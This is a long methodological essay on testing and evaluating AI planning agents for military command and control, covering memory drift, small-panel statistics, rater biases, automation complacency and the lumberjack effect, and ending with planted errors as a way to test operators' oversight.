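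Memory is one reason. Testers normally assume their results remain valid until someone changes the software, but an agent that keeps information between sessions can change its behaviour without a new version. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a naval picture across changes of watch. It passes on its own inferences along with the sensor reports, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. If the agent guessed on Monday that a trawler was hostile, the officer on watch on Thursday may treat that guess as a sensor report. Wiping the memory would restore the tested system but would also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

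Two staffs could give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither staff made a mistake. The agent makes many choices in sequence, and each affects the next. If it makes 20 choices and has a 95% chance of repeating each one, two runs will follow the same path only about 36% of the time. A good grade for one plan is only weak evidence about the next, so testers have to run the same problem repeatedly to see how much the quality varies.

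The third difficulty is that approval can become routine. Many military plans for AI rely on a person to accept or reject each recommendation. Richard and colleagues point out that this works only if the person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene. An officer who has approved forty sound plans in a week may approve the forty-first after only a glance, and the log will record a human approval for every plan. Richard and colleagues identify this problem but do not assess methods for testing it, partly because people can't learn how far to rely on a system whose performance keeps changing.

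Richard and colleagues argue mostly from how agents work. They did no experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have better methods than the public documents describe. They give good reasons to doubt broad assurances, but do not show how often fielded agents behave differently than they did in tests. They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within set limits on a defined type of mission. Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring agents after fielding, and each test result would need conditions under which it expires.

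### Which version did the operator rate?

The same problems affect operators' ratings. In MASH, developers changed their tools during the two weeks, so an operator who scored a tool 2 out of 5 on the first Tuesday and another who scored it 4 on the second Thursday may have rated rather different software, and an average of 3 would describe neither version. Evaluators could avoid this by freezing the software for the final runs, collecting the main ratings then, and using earlier comments to improve the software beforehand.

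An agent with memory can change during a trial even if its code is frozen. Suppose the first officer repeatedly rejects plans that depend on one tanker aircraft. The agent stores these rejections and shows the next officer fewer such plans. She may rate the agent higher because her predecessor has in effect trained it, or lower because she would have liked to use the tanker. Changing the order in which officers use the high- and low-autonomy configurations doesn't solve this, because the agent's memory carries over from one officer's session to the next.

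Clearing the agent's memory before each session makes the comparison fair, but operators then rate a new agent, while units in the field will use one with months of accumulated history. A trial could have operators rate the agent first with an empty memory and then with a memory saved from a long exercise, using the same saved copy for everyone. If the ratings differ, the buyer knows that ratings of a new agent are a poor guide to how operators will rate it after months of use.

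An AI agent can produce a different plan each time it is given the same problem. If eight officers each request a plan and receive eight different ones, evaluators can't tell how much of the variation in ratings comes from the officers and how much from the plans. Evaluators could instead save five of the agent's plans for the same problem and have every officer rate all five without knowing their source. Reporting the average rating for each plan would show a commander whether any were much worse than the rest. For example, if four plans averaged 4 and one averaged 1, the overall average of 3.4 would hide the poor plan. This method would only measure opinions of the plans, so officers would still have to use the live system to judge what it is like to work with.

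A rating should come with a record of the date and of the model, instructions, tools, data sources and memory that the operator used. Agent Network will draw on live intelligence, so its data may change every day even if its code does not. A new data source is therefore as good a reason as new software to have operators compare the current version with a saved copy of the old one.

Planting bad plans in the scenario, as suggested for TECUMSA, would also reveal more about routine approval after a month of use than in a short trial, where developers and observers are nearby and officers are likely to check recommendations carefully.

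## What a handful of raters can and cannot show

Recording which version operators rated makes their scores easier to interpret, but a small panel still limits what those scores can show. In many trials in this field, organisers draw conclusions about a whole force from fewer than ten people. Allied IMPACT's trial, for example, used seven experts. Simple calculations show how much so few ratings can establish, although how organisers choose and treat the panel often matters more than its size.

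### Six out of seven

Suppose seven operators try a new station and six approve of it. The panel's approval rate is 86%, but the rate among all operators could be quite different. An exact 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate p at which a panel of seven would produce six or more approvals only 2.5% of the time:

7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.42.

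The first term is the chance of exactly six approvals, since any one of the seven could be the dissenter, and the second is the chance of seven. The upper end is the rate at which six or fewer approvals would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁷ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.996.

The interval runs from about 42% to 99.6%, so the result is consistent with a station that most operators would reject and with one that almost all would welcome. If all seven approve, the interval runs from about 59%, the approval rate p at which p⁷ = 0.025, to 100%.

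Part of this width comes from the method. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that exact intervals are wider than approximate ones because they are guaranteed to include the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. For six out of seven, the Wilson interval, a common approximation, is 49% to 97%, which is not much more useful to a buyer.

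Seven raters leave wide uncertainty about operators' approval even when they are a large share of the few people qualified to operate such a station. If the force had only 20 qualified operators and the seven were a random selection from them, six approvals would still be compatible with anything from 10 to 19 approvals among the 20.

### Seven people and two configurations

In an invented comparison, seven operators use a station with its agents on and with them off, and each says which they prefer. If operators were equally likely to choose either, the seven answers would be like coin tosses, with 2⁷ = 128 equally likely outcomes. Eight of these have at least six votes for agents-on, and another eight have at least six for agents-off. A two-sided sign test counts both:

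- six of seven: p = 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125
- seven of seven: p = 2 ÷ 128 = 0.016

Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so a panel of seven qualifies only if it is unanimous. Even if 80% of all operators preferred agents-on, a random panel of seven would unanimously prefer it only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. This test would reach 80% power only if about 97% of all operators preferred agents-on, because 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.8.

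Ratings contain more information than votes because they also record how large each person's difference is. The usual test is the paired t test. Its effect size, d, is the average difference between the two configurations' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. With seven people, the observed d multiplied by √7 must exceed 2.45 for the difference to be significant. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true d multiplied by √7 must be about 3.4, so the true d must be about 1.28.

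A d of 1.28 is a very large effect. If operators' differences in NASA-TLX workload had a standard deviation of 15 points, the agents would have to reduce workload by about 19 points on average. In the drone-labelling experiment, moving from manual labelling to the veto condition reduced it by less than nine points. If the differences followed a normal curve, about 90% of operators would find the work lighter with the agents on.

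A few more people help, though not at every step:

| Operators | Votes needed for p < 0.05 | True preference needed for 80% power | Smallest d with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 97% | 1.28 |
| 8 | 8 | 97% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 9 | 92% | 1.00 |
| 12 | 10 | 87% | 0.89 |

An eighth operator barely improves the preference test, because all eight must still agree. With twelve operators, two can disagree with the rest. Smaller effects need far more people than any trial of this kind could recruit. *Statistical Inferences Using Effect Sizes in Human Endothelial Function Research*, a medical paper with a table for the paired t test, lists 19 pairs of measurements for a d of 0.69 and 102 for a d of 0.28. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* gives an example in which an effect of 0.15 requires at least 351 participants.

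Even when the size of a panel is fixed, evaluators can work out beforehand what size of effect it could detect. *Sample Size Justification*, a textbook chapter, calls this a sensitivity power analysis. This analysis would prevent some misreadings of null results. For example, NASA's trial with ten drone pilots could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, so its null result on workload doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

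### How people get onto the panel

These calculations all assume that the panel is a random sample of the operators it represents. Organisers usually choose experts who are available, interested and known to them, and the interval does not account for this.

Relying on volunteers can bias the ratings heavily. Suppose 60% of a force's operators would approve of a station, and those operators are three times as likely as the rest to volunteer for the trial. They would then make up 82% of the volunteers. A panel of seven volunteers would have a 63% chance of producing at least six approvals, compared with 16% for a random panel. Recruiting more volunteers would not remove the bias, because the confidence interval would narrow around 82% instead of 60%.

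The U.S. Code defines operational testing, the final stage of testing for military equipment, as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether the equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A retired colonel who has followed autonomy research for ten years is not a typical user, though he may be an excellent critic of a prototype.

Even a random sample of operators would be working in a quiet simulator, so their ratings might not hold under stress. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that methods for testing human-autonomy teams assume predictable and generalisable human responses, and that this assumption may fail in fast-changing or stressful conditions.

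### What the experts are expert in

A survey by Sonalysts, a US defence contractor, shows that military experts may not have expertise in the technology in question. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues ran the survey to get advice on building a simulated environment for research on teams of people and AI (*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, 2023). They invited 13 of the company's own employees with military backgrounds and C2 experience, and 12 completed it.

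Five of the twelve respondents said they used no autonomous systems. Another five mentioned systems such as car navigation, recommender systems, computer games and basic automation aboard ships. McCarthy and colleagues concluded that their experts had "little or no experience with autonomous agents", and none with agents mature enough to count as teammates. The survey's example was also a planned US approach to connecting all the services' sensors and forces. Five respondents didn't know how teams would be organised under it, and the researchers had told those without direct experience to draw on what they knew of ordinary military planning.

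These people could still give useful advice. They knew how staffs pass information to a commander, how they use chat, radio and email, and what happens when a message arrives late. They also had clear professional views on authority, and one objected to ever letting software use weapons without a human decision.

Their answers about agents are weaker evidence. The most popular agent feature was notifying teammates of progress and changes, which averaged 4.67 out of 5, but someone who has never supervised a dozen agents may not foresee how distracting the notifications would be. Such answers are good enough for finding ideas for a test environment, which was the researchers' aim, but they would be a poor basis for deciding how much authority to give an agent in combat.

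Evaluators should therefore ask raters about their experience with the specific technology as well as their rank and years of service, and let them decline questions they can't answer. But *Discussion on Including Neutral Responses on Survey Questions* (2015), a Pentagon memo since replaced by a later one, advised testers against offering a "no opinion" option outside the scale, because analysts treat such answers as missing data and small tests need every answer.

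That advice makes sense for asking a driver whether a seat is comfortable, but it works badly when an officer has to rate software's resistance to cyber-attack after using it for an hour. If he has no idea and marks the midpoint, his answer will count as a considered judgment that the software is average. Five informed ratings and two "don't know" answers are more useful than seven ratings of unknown quality.

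### Averages and long questionnaires

Averages can misrepresent a small panel. The Sonalysts experts rated whether the research environment should give operators real-time feedback on their performance. Four disagreed and nobody was neutral. The published standard deviation implies that five agreed and three strongly agreed. A third of the panel therefore opposed the idea, although the average of 3.6 suggests mild approval. McCarthy and colleagues noticed the split and marked the feature for further discussion.

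Averaging also treats the steps on a scale as equal, although the answers show only which ratings are higher, not by how much. Suppose two stations each get seven ratings. The first gets seven 4s and the second gets four 5s, two 3s and a 2, so both average 4.0. If raters think the step from "good" to "excellent" is twice as large as the other steps, a 5 should count as 6, and the second station averages 4.6 and ranks first. If a 2 means that the station is unusable and should count as 0, the second station averages 3.7 and ranks second. With seven raters, a report can print every answer. To compare configurations, it can also give the number of people who rated each one higher, which requires no assumption about the size of the steps.

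Each scale added to a questionnaire also raises the chance that a coincidence will look like a finding. If the agents have no effect and evaluators test 20 independent scales at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real scales overlap, so the true figure is usually lower, but still far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction, the standard remedy for running several tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For four scales, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125. The lowest p-value seven people can produce in a sign test is 0.016, so even a unanimous panel can't reach significance with four or more scales. Researchers running a small trial should therefore choose one or two main measures in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

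### Practice and order

Suppose practice adds 10 points to an operator's score on the second run and the agents add 5. Operators who start with the agents off will seem to gain 15 points from them, while those who start with the agents on will seem to lose 5. Counterbalancing means having half the participants follow each order. The average of 15 and −5 is then 5, the agents' actual effect.

This is exact only if the two groups are the same size. With seven operators, four of whom start with the agents off, the estimate is (4 × 15 − 3 × 5) ÷ 7, or about 6.4, instead of the 5 that equal groups would give. An even number of operators, split equally, avoids this error.

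Counterbalancing also assumes that practice helps equally in both orders. Operators who start with the agents on may learn little about planning routes by hand, so practice might improve their second run by only 4 points. They would then seem to gain 1 point from the agents, and the average across both orders would be 8, which overstates the agents' benefit. Thorough practice before the first run reduces this problem because it leaves less to learn during the trial. Reporting results separately for each order helps readers see whether a problem remains, although groups of four or six can reveal only a large one.

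Unequal training can also bias the comparison. A day on each configuration doesn't prepare everyone equally, because some configurations take longer to learn and some participants have used something similar for years. It is fairer to have operators practise with each configuration until they can complete a set mission within a set time. Evaluators record how long this takes, which is also useful to a buyer, who has to pay for the training.

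### What else differs between the configurations

IMPACT's experiment could not separate the effects of the display from those of the agents. One way to do this is to test the old and new displays, each with the agents on and off. An operator who tried all four combinations would provide an estimate of each effect and of whether the agents help more with one display than the other. This takes twice as many runs as comparing two combinations, and the old display may have no way to show what the agents are doing.

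It is cheaper to use one station and switch its agents off. But developers who have spent three years on a planning agent may have spent only a week on the manual route tool that replaces it. If drawing a route by hand takes 14 clicks when it could take five, the agents will appear to save time that a better manual tool would also have saved. The low-autonomy configuration should be one that a competent team would field, and somebody other than the agents' developers should check it.

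Even official tests may not compare new equipment with anything else. For major programmes, the Pentagon's test director must report whether the equipment is effective and suitable for combat, which does not require a comparison. A 2017 law, described in a note in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the services report how new equipment performed against the old, but only if the data are available without additional testing.

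### Raters who know what the organisers want

Participants often notice what the organisers hope to find, through cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. In *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) report on 450 interviews in Bangalore. People were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed that the interviewer had developed it. Military officers may be less inclined to please a researcher, but they often work for the organisation that paid for the prototype. According to Pongracic and colleagues, the programme behind Allied IMPACT set out to "enhance, demonstrate and evaluate" the military utility of autonomous systems, so it had to judge technology that it was also supposed to promote.

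Telling people that a product is new also affects how they rate it and how well they perform with it. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically but differed in colour or font, and the researchers labelled one "old" and the other "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" one. Participants rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher and missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse.

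This bias appeared even though Ma and colleagues fully counterbalanced the order of the products and labels, so counterbalancing does not remove it. If 77% of operators would choose whichever station they thought was new, a panel of seven would give that station at least six votes about half the time, even if the two stations were identical. The 77% was the highest figure in the study and came from everyday products rather than military ones. Still, a six-to-one preference for the new station is not strong evidence that its agents are good.

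Evaluators can call the configurations "blue" and "green", avoid mentioning which is new, and keep the developers out of the room, though operators will still be able to tell whether agents are working. For major weapon programmes, Title 10 of federal law bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test, except in jobs they would also do when the system is used in combat. Contractors who helped develop the system also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. These rules don't cover research prototypes, but a laboratory could follow the same principle by borrowing evaluators from another.

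Group debriefs reduce the amount of independent information. If r is the correlation between any two raters' answers that comes from influencing each other, n raters are worth about

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. With seven raters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 7 ÷ 4, or fewer than two. Discussion is still valuable, because one officer's remark may remind another of a fault they had forgotten. Evaluators only need to collect everyone's private ratings first and keep those as the official scores, even if people change their minds later.

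### What small panels do well

A small panel is much better at finding faults than at estimating approval. If a menu confuses 30% of operators, the chance that it will confuse at least one of seven is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%. Developers can then look at what happened and fix the menu without knowing whether it confuses 20% or 40% of operators.

A small panel's open-ended comments can be more useful than its ratings, because an operational objection can be valid even if only one rater raises it. If one officer in a panel of seven points out that a plan sends a tanker aircraft within range of enemy missiles, the developers can check this on the map, even if the other six missed it.

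Small panels also cost less, take less time and need fewer qualified operators, who are scarce. A squadron may be able to spare eight people for two days but not 60. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) lists small-scale screening or guiding tests among the components of planning a larger test. A panel of seven could show that the scenario is too easy or the training too short before anyone pays for a bigger trial.

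A panel that finds no fault is much less informative. A problem that affects 5% of operators has only a 30% chance of appearing among seven people. If all seven get through the trial without difficulty, the exact interval still allows for a problem that affects up to 41% of operators.

### A design for eight to twelve operators

Current US guidance leaves evaluators to work out much of the evaluation design themselves. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational tests of AI-enabled systems to cover usability, accuracy and response time, but it excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. The 2025 guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and it describes the Department of Defense's measures of human-autonomy teaming as not yet "comprehensive or mature". Neither document therefore covers an AI planner that uses a language model and only makes recommendations.

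Older advice on surveys is more practical. DOT&E's *Survey Pre-Testing and Administration in Operational Test and Evaluation* (2017), a memo from the Pentagon's test director since replaced by another, said that test plans routinely failed to specify who would receive a survey and under what conditions. It required plans to state the goal of each measure, the number of users, their groups, the conditions for each group, when users would answer, and how analysts would link the answers to conditions and performance. Its example divides 20 users between an old truck and a new one. In a panel of twelve, each operator should use both configurations, because a comparison between two groups of six would have 80% power only if the groups differed by about 1.8 standard deviations.

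Two configurations and two equally difficult scenarios produce four possible sequences:

| Group | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents off, scenario A | Agents on, scenario B |
| 2 | Agents on, scenario A | Agents off, scenario B |
| 3 | Agents off, scenario B | Agents on, scenario A |
| 4 | Agents on, scenario B | Agents off, scenario A |

The groups should be equal, so the panel should have eight or twelve members. Twelve is better because a panel of eight would have to be unanimous in the preference test, while a panel of twelve can include one dissenter even at the stricter threshold this design needs. Evaluators should draw names by lot from a unit's list of qualified operators, assign them to groups at random, and report how many declined. This gives a random sample of one unit, not of the whole force, but it is much better than a panel of enthusiastic volunteers.

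Both configurations run on the same station with the same displays, and evaluators from outside the development team write down exactly what the agents may do in each. The evaluators also test any new questions on a few people who did not write them. Operators train on both configurations until they meet a standard, which might take a day and a half, and complete both runs in the next half day. For twelve people, the total is 24 operator-days.

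Each run should include many similar events, such as 20 intruder alerts, because repetition makes up for some of the shortage of people. Assume that the time the agents save varies between operators with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and that a single pair of matched alerts adds random variation of 40 seconds. With n operators and m pairs of alerts each, the standard error of the average saving is

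√(10² ÷ n + 40² ÷ nm).

For eight operators, this is 14.6 seconds with one pair of alerts and 4.7 seconds with 20. More alerts can never bring it below 3.5 seconds with only eight operators. Analysts must not treat the 160 pairs as independent results. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the standard solution, a statistical model that allows for the similarity between observations from the same group, here the same operator.

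Operators rate workload immediately after each run. After the second run, they say privately which configuration they would rather use and why, before the group debrief. Before the trial, the evaluators name response time as the main performance measure and preference as the main opinion measure, and set the significance threshold for each at 0.025 because there are two. A preference shared by ten of twelve operators (p = 0.039) would then not be significant, but one shared by eleven (p = 0.006) would be. The evaluators treat all other measures as exploratory and report each person's scores.

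If the answer is unclear, a second unit can repeat the trial, and analysts can combine the results because the scenarios, questions and configurations are the same. The evaluators need to plan this before they see any data. If they keep adding units until p drops below the threshold, they are more likely to get a significant result by chance.

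## Whether ratings predict performance, especially when automation fails

A trial with twelve operators and a fair comparator can show which configuration they prefer, but a buyer also needs to know whether they perform best with it. They often do while the automation works, but when it fails, they may be slowest to recover with the configuration they rated highest.

### Less work, or work that feels lighter

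Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, had 24 people, aged 18 to 32, steer a robot arm in the next room along a curved path on a screen. The software blended the person's steering with the robot's own:

command = γ × robot's input + (1 − γ) × person's input.

The researchers compared low autonomy (γ = 0.2) with high autonomy (γ = 0.8). Every participant used both levels, and half started with each. During each ten-second run, participants also tapped a memorised rhythm on a keyboard. If steering took less attention, their tapping should have become more accurate. An eye tracker measured the size of their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. After every five runs, participants filled in NASA-TLX and a trust questionnaire.

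| Measure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | F(1, 22) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in following the path | 2.16 cm | 0.83 cm | 129.0 | < 0.001 |
| Self-rated workload | higher | lower | 46.6 | < 0.001 |
| Self-rated trust | lower | higher | 41.4 | < 0.001 |
| Tapping error, short intervals | 7.5% | 5.5% | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| Tapping error, long intervals | 8.1% | 6.8% | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Pupil index | no clear difference | no clear difference | 0.1 | 0.77 |

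F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the unexplained variation, and here it had to exceed about 4.3 to be significant. Autonomy accounted for about 26% of the variation in workload ratings and almost none of the variation in the pupil index.

These results don't necessarily conflict. NASA-TLX includes scales for performance and frustration, so participants who see the arm staying on the path can give lower scores without having thought any less hard. Tapping measures spare attention, but participants may have put it into the steering, which they described as "more manageable and interesting" with high autonomy. The tapping test was also imprecise. For short intervals, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in error of nearly 6 percentage points to a rise of nearly 2.

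Participants may also have steered less carefully with high autonomy. If the arm followed its commands perfectly, the blend would have reduced a person's steering error to 80% of its size with low autonomy and 20% with high autonomy. The measured errors would then mean that people's hands were off by about 2.7 cm with low autonomy and 4.2 cm with high autonomy. Lag in the arm could explain some of that difference, but Pan and colleagues also suggest that automation may lead people to make less effort. If so, the workload ratings would be accurate but would partly reflect that reduced effort.

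Pupil size is ambiguous for a similar reason. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, an experiment with armoured-vehicle crews, pupils were 0.145 mm smaller and eyelids were less open under high automation. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the crews had become lax, but an evaluator looking only for lower workload might have counted it as a benefit.

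The robot in Pan and colleagues' experiment knew the correct path and never failed. If it had aimed 5 cm too far left, a person working with the low-autonomy version could have cancelled the error by steering 1.25 cm to the right of the path. With the high-autonomy version, which earned more trust, the person would have had to steer 20 cm to the right.

### When people prefer less help

Ratings don't always favour the most automated version. In *Beyond Task Performance*, Kille, Robens and colleagues (2025) attached a power drill to a robot arm that guided people toward the right position and angle. They analysed data from 26 participants, who each drilled with four levels of support. Participants drilled at more accurate angles and heights as support increased, but took about as long at every level.

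Participants' sense of control over the drill averaged 4.0 out of 7 with no guidance, 5.2 with light guidance and 3.3 with the strongest guidance. They also felt more absorbed in the work with light guidance than with the strongest, but they were as satisfied with their results at the strongest level as at the medium one. Ratings of control would therefore have led evaluators to prefer a less accurate version, but ratings of satisfaction with results would not have.

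Full automation scores better on some questions than on others. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a 2026 study of robots that help with daily activities, 28 participants rated the fully automated version lowest in workload and highest in usability. A C2 trial could likewise reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it asked operators how hard they worked or how much control they had.

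### The lumberjack effect

In their 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments to find out what happens as automation takes over more of a task. They concluded that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but worsens situation awareness and performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

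They measured each relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. For each experiment, they ranked the configurations by amount of automation and again by each outcome, then averaged the taus:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | < 0.001 |
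| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The others are close to the usual threshold for significance even with one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a difference. The researchers ranked one configuration above another if the difference was statistically significant, so a two-second delay and a two-minute delay could produce the same tau. A commander therefore can't use these figures to estimate how much a failure would harm performance.

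Onnasch and colleagues thought the danger was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. Their average tau was −0.90, which justifies more experiments but doesn't establish a firm rule. The idea is plausible. Once agents choose the vehicles, for example, an operator may miss a problem like the quadcopter's fogged lens.

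"Breakdown" here meant only that the automation stopped and people had to do its work themselves. AI planners can also fail by continuing to produce plausible but flawed plans, and then the operator gets no signal to take over.

### Do experts show the same effect?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that these findings applied to skilled operators. In the four experiments without student participants, the taus for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, which average close to zero. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and its tau was 0.

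In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators on realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant. The crews' situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested how crews handled a plant failure rather than an automation failure. The automation helped crews work through procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the plant failed to close. That help might well make people better at dealing with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the automation itself to stop or recommend a wrong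 step.

This is a strong objection, and it applies to many C2 trials. An intruder at the fence is an emergency for the base, but it doesn't mean the agents have failed. A scenario with many intruders can test whether the agents help in a crisis, but it doesn't test what happens when they send a vehicle to the wrong place.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. Someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each order of conditions, it might have missed a real effect on failures.

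The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. As automation increased, they reported more of the problems that come from losing touch with the work. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures showed no such harm, while Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more. The ratings are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show whether the crews would have recovered more slowly if the assistant had failed.

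The two sides still disagree about what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation safety events to argue against defining it too narrowly. A commentary, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), suggests that classifying failures that involve automation could help testers find hazards in operational systems. For a C2 station, the classification might include an agent that stops, misses an event, reports a false one, recommends a bad plan or carries out a good plan badly. Operators may be better at catching some of these failures than others.

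### A test with 204 people

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) assigned 204 students to one of two versions of a simulated air traffic control task. The lower-automation version highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant had to decide which pairs would come too close and change their altitude. The higher-automation version detected and resolved these conflicts itself. The researchers made both versions miss the same six of 30 conflicts and handle the rest.

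| | Result with higher automation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | higher | d = 0.95 |
| Time to resolve a missed conflict | 12.1 seconds longer | d = 0.46 |
| Share of missed conflicts resolved | no significant difference | – |
| Workload | slightly lower, not significant (p = 0.08) | – |

Participants therefore placed more trust in the version with which they recovered more slowly. In 12.1 seconds, an aircraft flying at 510 knots, the speed of one in the simulation, travels about 1.7 nautical miles, a third of the minimum separation. The higher trust did not reflect the slower recovery, but it was partly reasonable, because the lower-automation version also highlighted pairs that were not in conflict, and people using it raised more false alarms.

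Ratings were more useful for following one person over time. Participants rated their workload and fatigue every three minutes. The odds that someone would resolve the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point their workload rose above their own average, and by a factor of 1.4 for each point of fatigue above their average. This suggests recording workload during a mission as well as after it, since an average could hide the few minutes when an operator is most likely to miss an error.

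Trust predicted performance less consistently. When a participant's trust rose above their own average, they were more likely to catch a missed conflict. In the team's earlier study, however, participants recovered more slowly after their trust rose.

An older experiment on simulated weapon release also supports keeping the operator involved. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the release to them than when the computer did everything. The researchers based their recommendation to leave the final release to pilots on performance, regardless of what pilots might prefer.

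### How over-reliance escapes the questionnaire

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of over-reliance. Automation complacency is a general expectation that the technology will work, without knowing whether it will. Automation bias is relying on the technology without monitoring or checking it. An operator is complacent if she assumes that the southern fence is quiet because no agent has reported anything. She shows automation bias if she approves a quadcopter without checking its camera and so misses that the lens has fogged up.

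Neither feels like a problem at the time, and both reduce the work, so they can improve a workload score. Self-rated awareness may not reveal them either. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which answers to SAGAT's questions reflected what people knew, while SART ratings were more closely related to their confidence.

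In an analysis of ratings from licensed control-room operators, two of SART's three parts (the demands of the situation and the attention available) grouped with NASA-TLX's scales for mental demand, time pressure and effort. If a new station scores better on both SART and NASA-TLX, evaluators may therefore have measured much the same feeling twice.

### When the preferred configuration is worse

Suppose a base has 100 alerts a month. In 95 of them, the agents are right, and high autonomy gets a vehicle to the scene 20 seconds sooner than low autonomy. In the other five, the agents misread a sensor and choose the wrong place. With low autonomy, the operator picks the destination herself and usually notices the mistake, but with high autonomy, the vehicle leaves before she has looked.

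Let p be the share of alerts in which the agents fail, g the time that high autonomy saves in a routine alert and L the extra time that it costs in a failure. High autonomy is better on average if

(1 − p)g > pL, or L < g(1 − p) ÷ p.

Here the limit is 20 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 380 seconds. If each failure costs four extra minutes, the base loses 1,200 seconds a month but saves 1,900, so high autonomy still comes out ahead. If each costs eight extra minutes, it loses 2,400 and low autonomy is better. The limit depends heavily on how often the agents fail:

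| Alerts in which the agents fail | Extra time per failure at which the ranking reverses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33 minutes |
| 5% | 6 minutes 20 seconds |
| 10% | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 1 minute 20 seconds |

This favours making agents more reliable, but the benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because operators who rarely see a failure may check less, which would raise L as p falls.

Average delay is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose the fuel store is three minutes from the fence, and the intruder reaches it in two of the five failures with high autonomy but in none with low autonomy. Leaving aside the other delays in those five alerts, high autonomy saves the base 1,900 seconds but allows two intrusions. The ranking reverses if the commander considers one intrusion worse than 950 seconds (about 16 minutes) of delay spread across routine alerts, as most commanders surely would.

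The operators might still prefer high autonomy, because it helped them 19 times out of 20. A demonstration with ten alerts has a 60% chance of showing no failures (0.95¹⁰). The real chance is probably higher, since developers tend to choose scenarios that their software can handle. Like NASA's trial with a scripted assistant that was always right, such a demonstration tests high autonomy under conditions that favour it. Adding more raters would make the average rating more precise, but it would still apply only to those conditions.

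### Planted errors

Evaluators can fix this by deliberately putting errors into the scenario, which is not technically difficult. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes a laboratory simulation in which automation performs each task at whatever reliability the experimenter sets. A C2 trial could add the same control to its allocation agent, or replace a few of the agent's recommendations with flawed ones prepared beforehand.

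Different operators should encounter automation errors at different times, so that the effects of the errors can be separated from those of fatigue or practice. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, a 2026 air traffic study, participants worked for eight minutes with high automation, eight with low automation and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. The malfunctions always came last, so fatigue or practice could explain some of their apparent effects.

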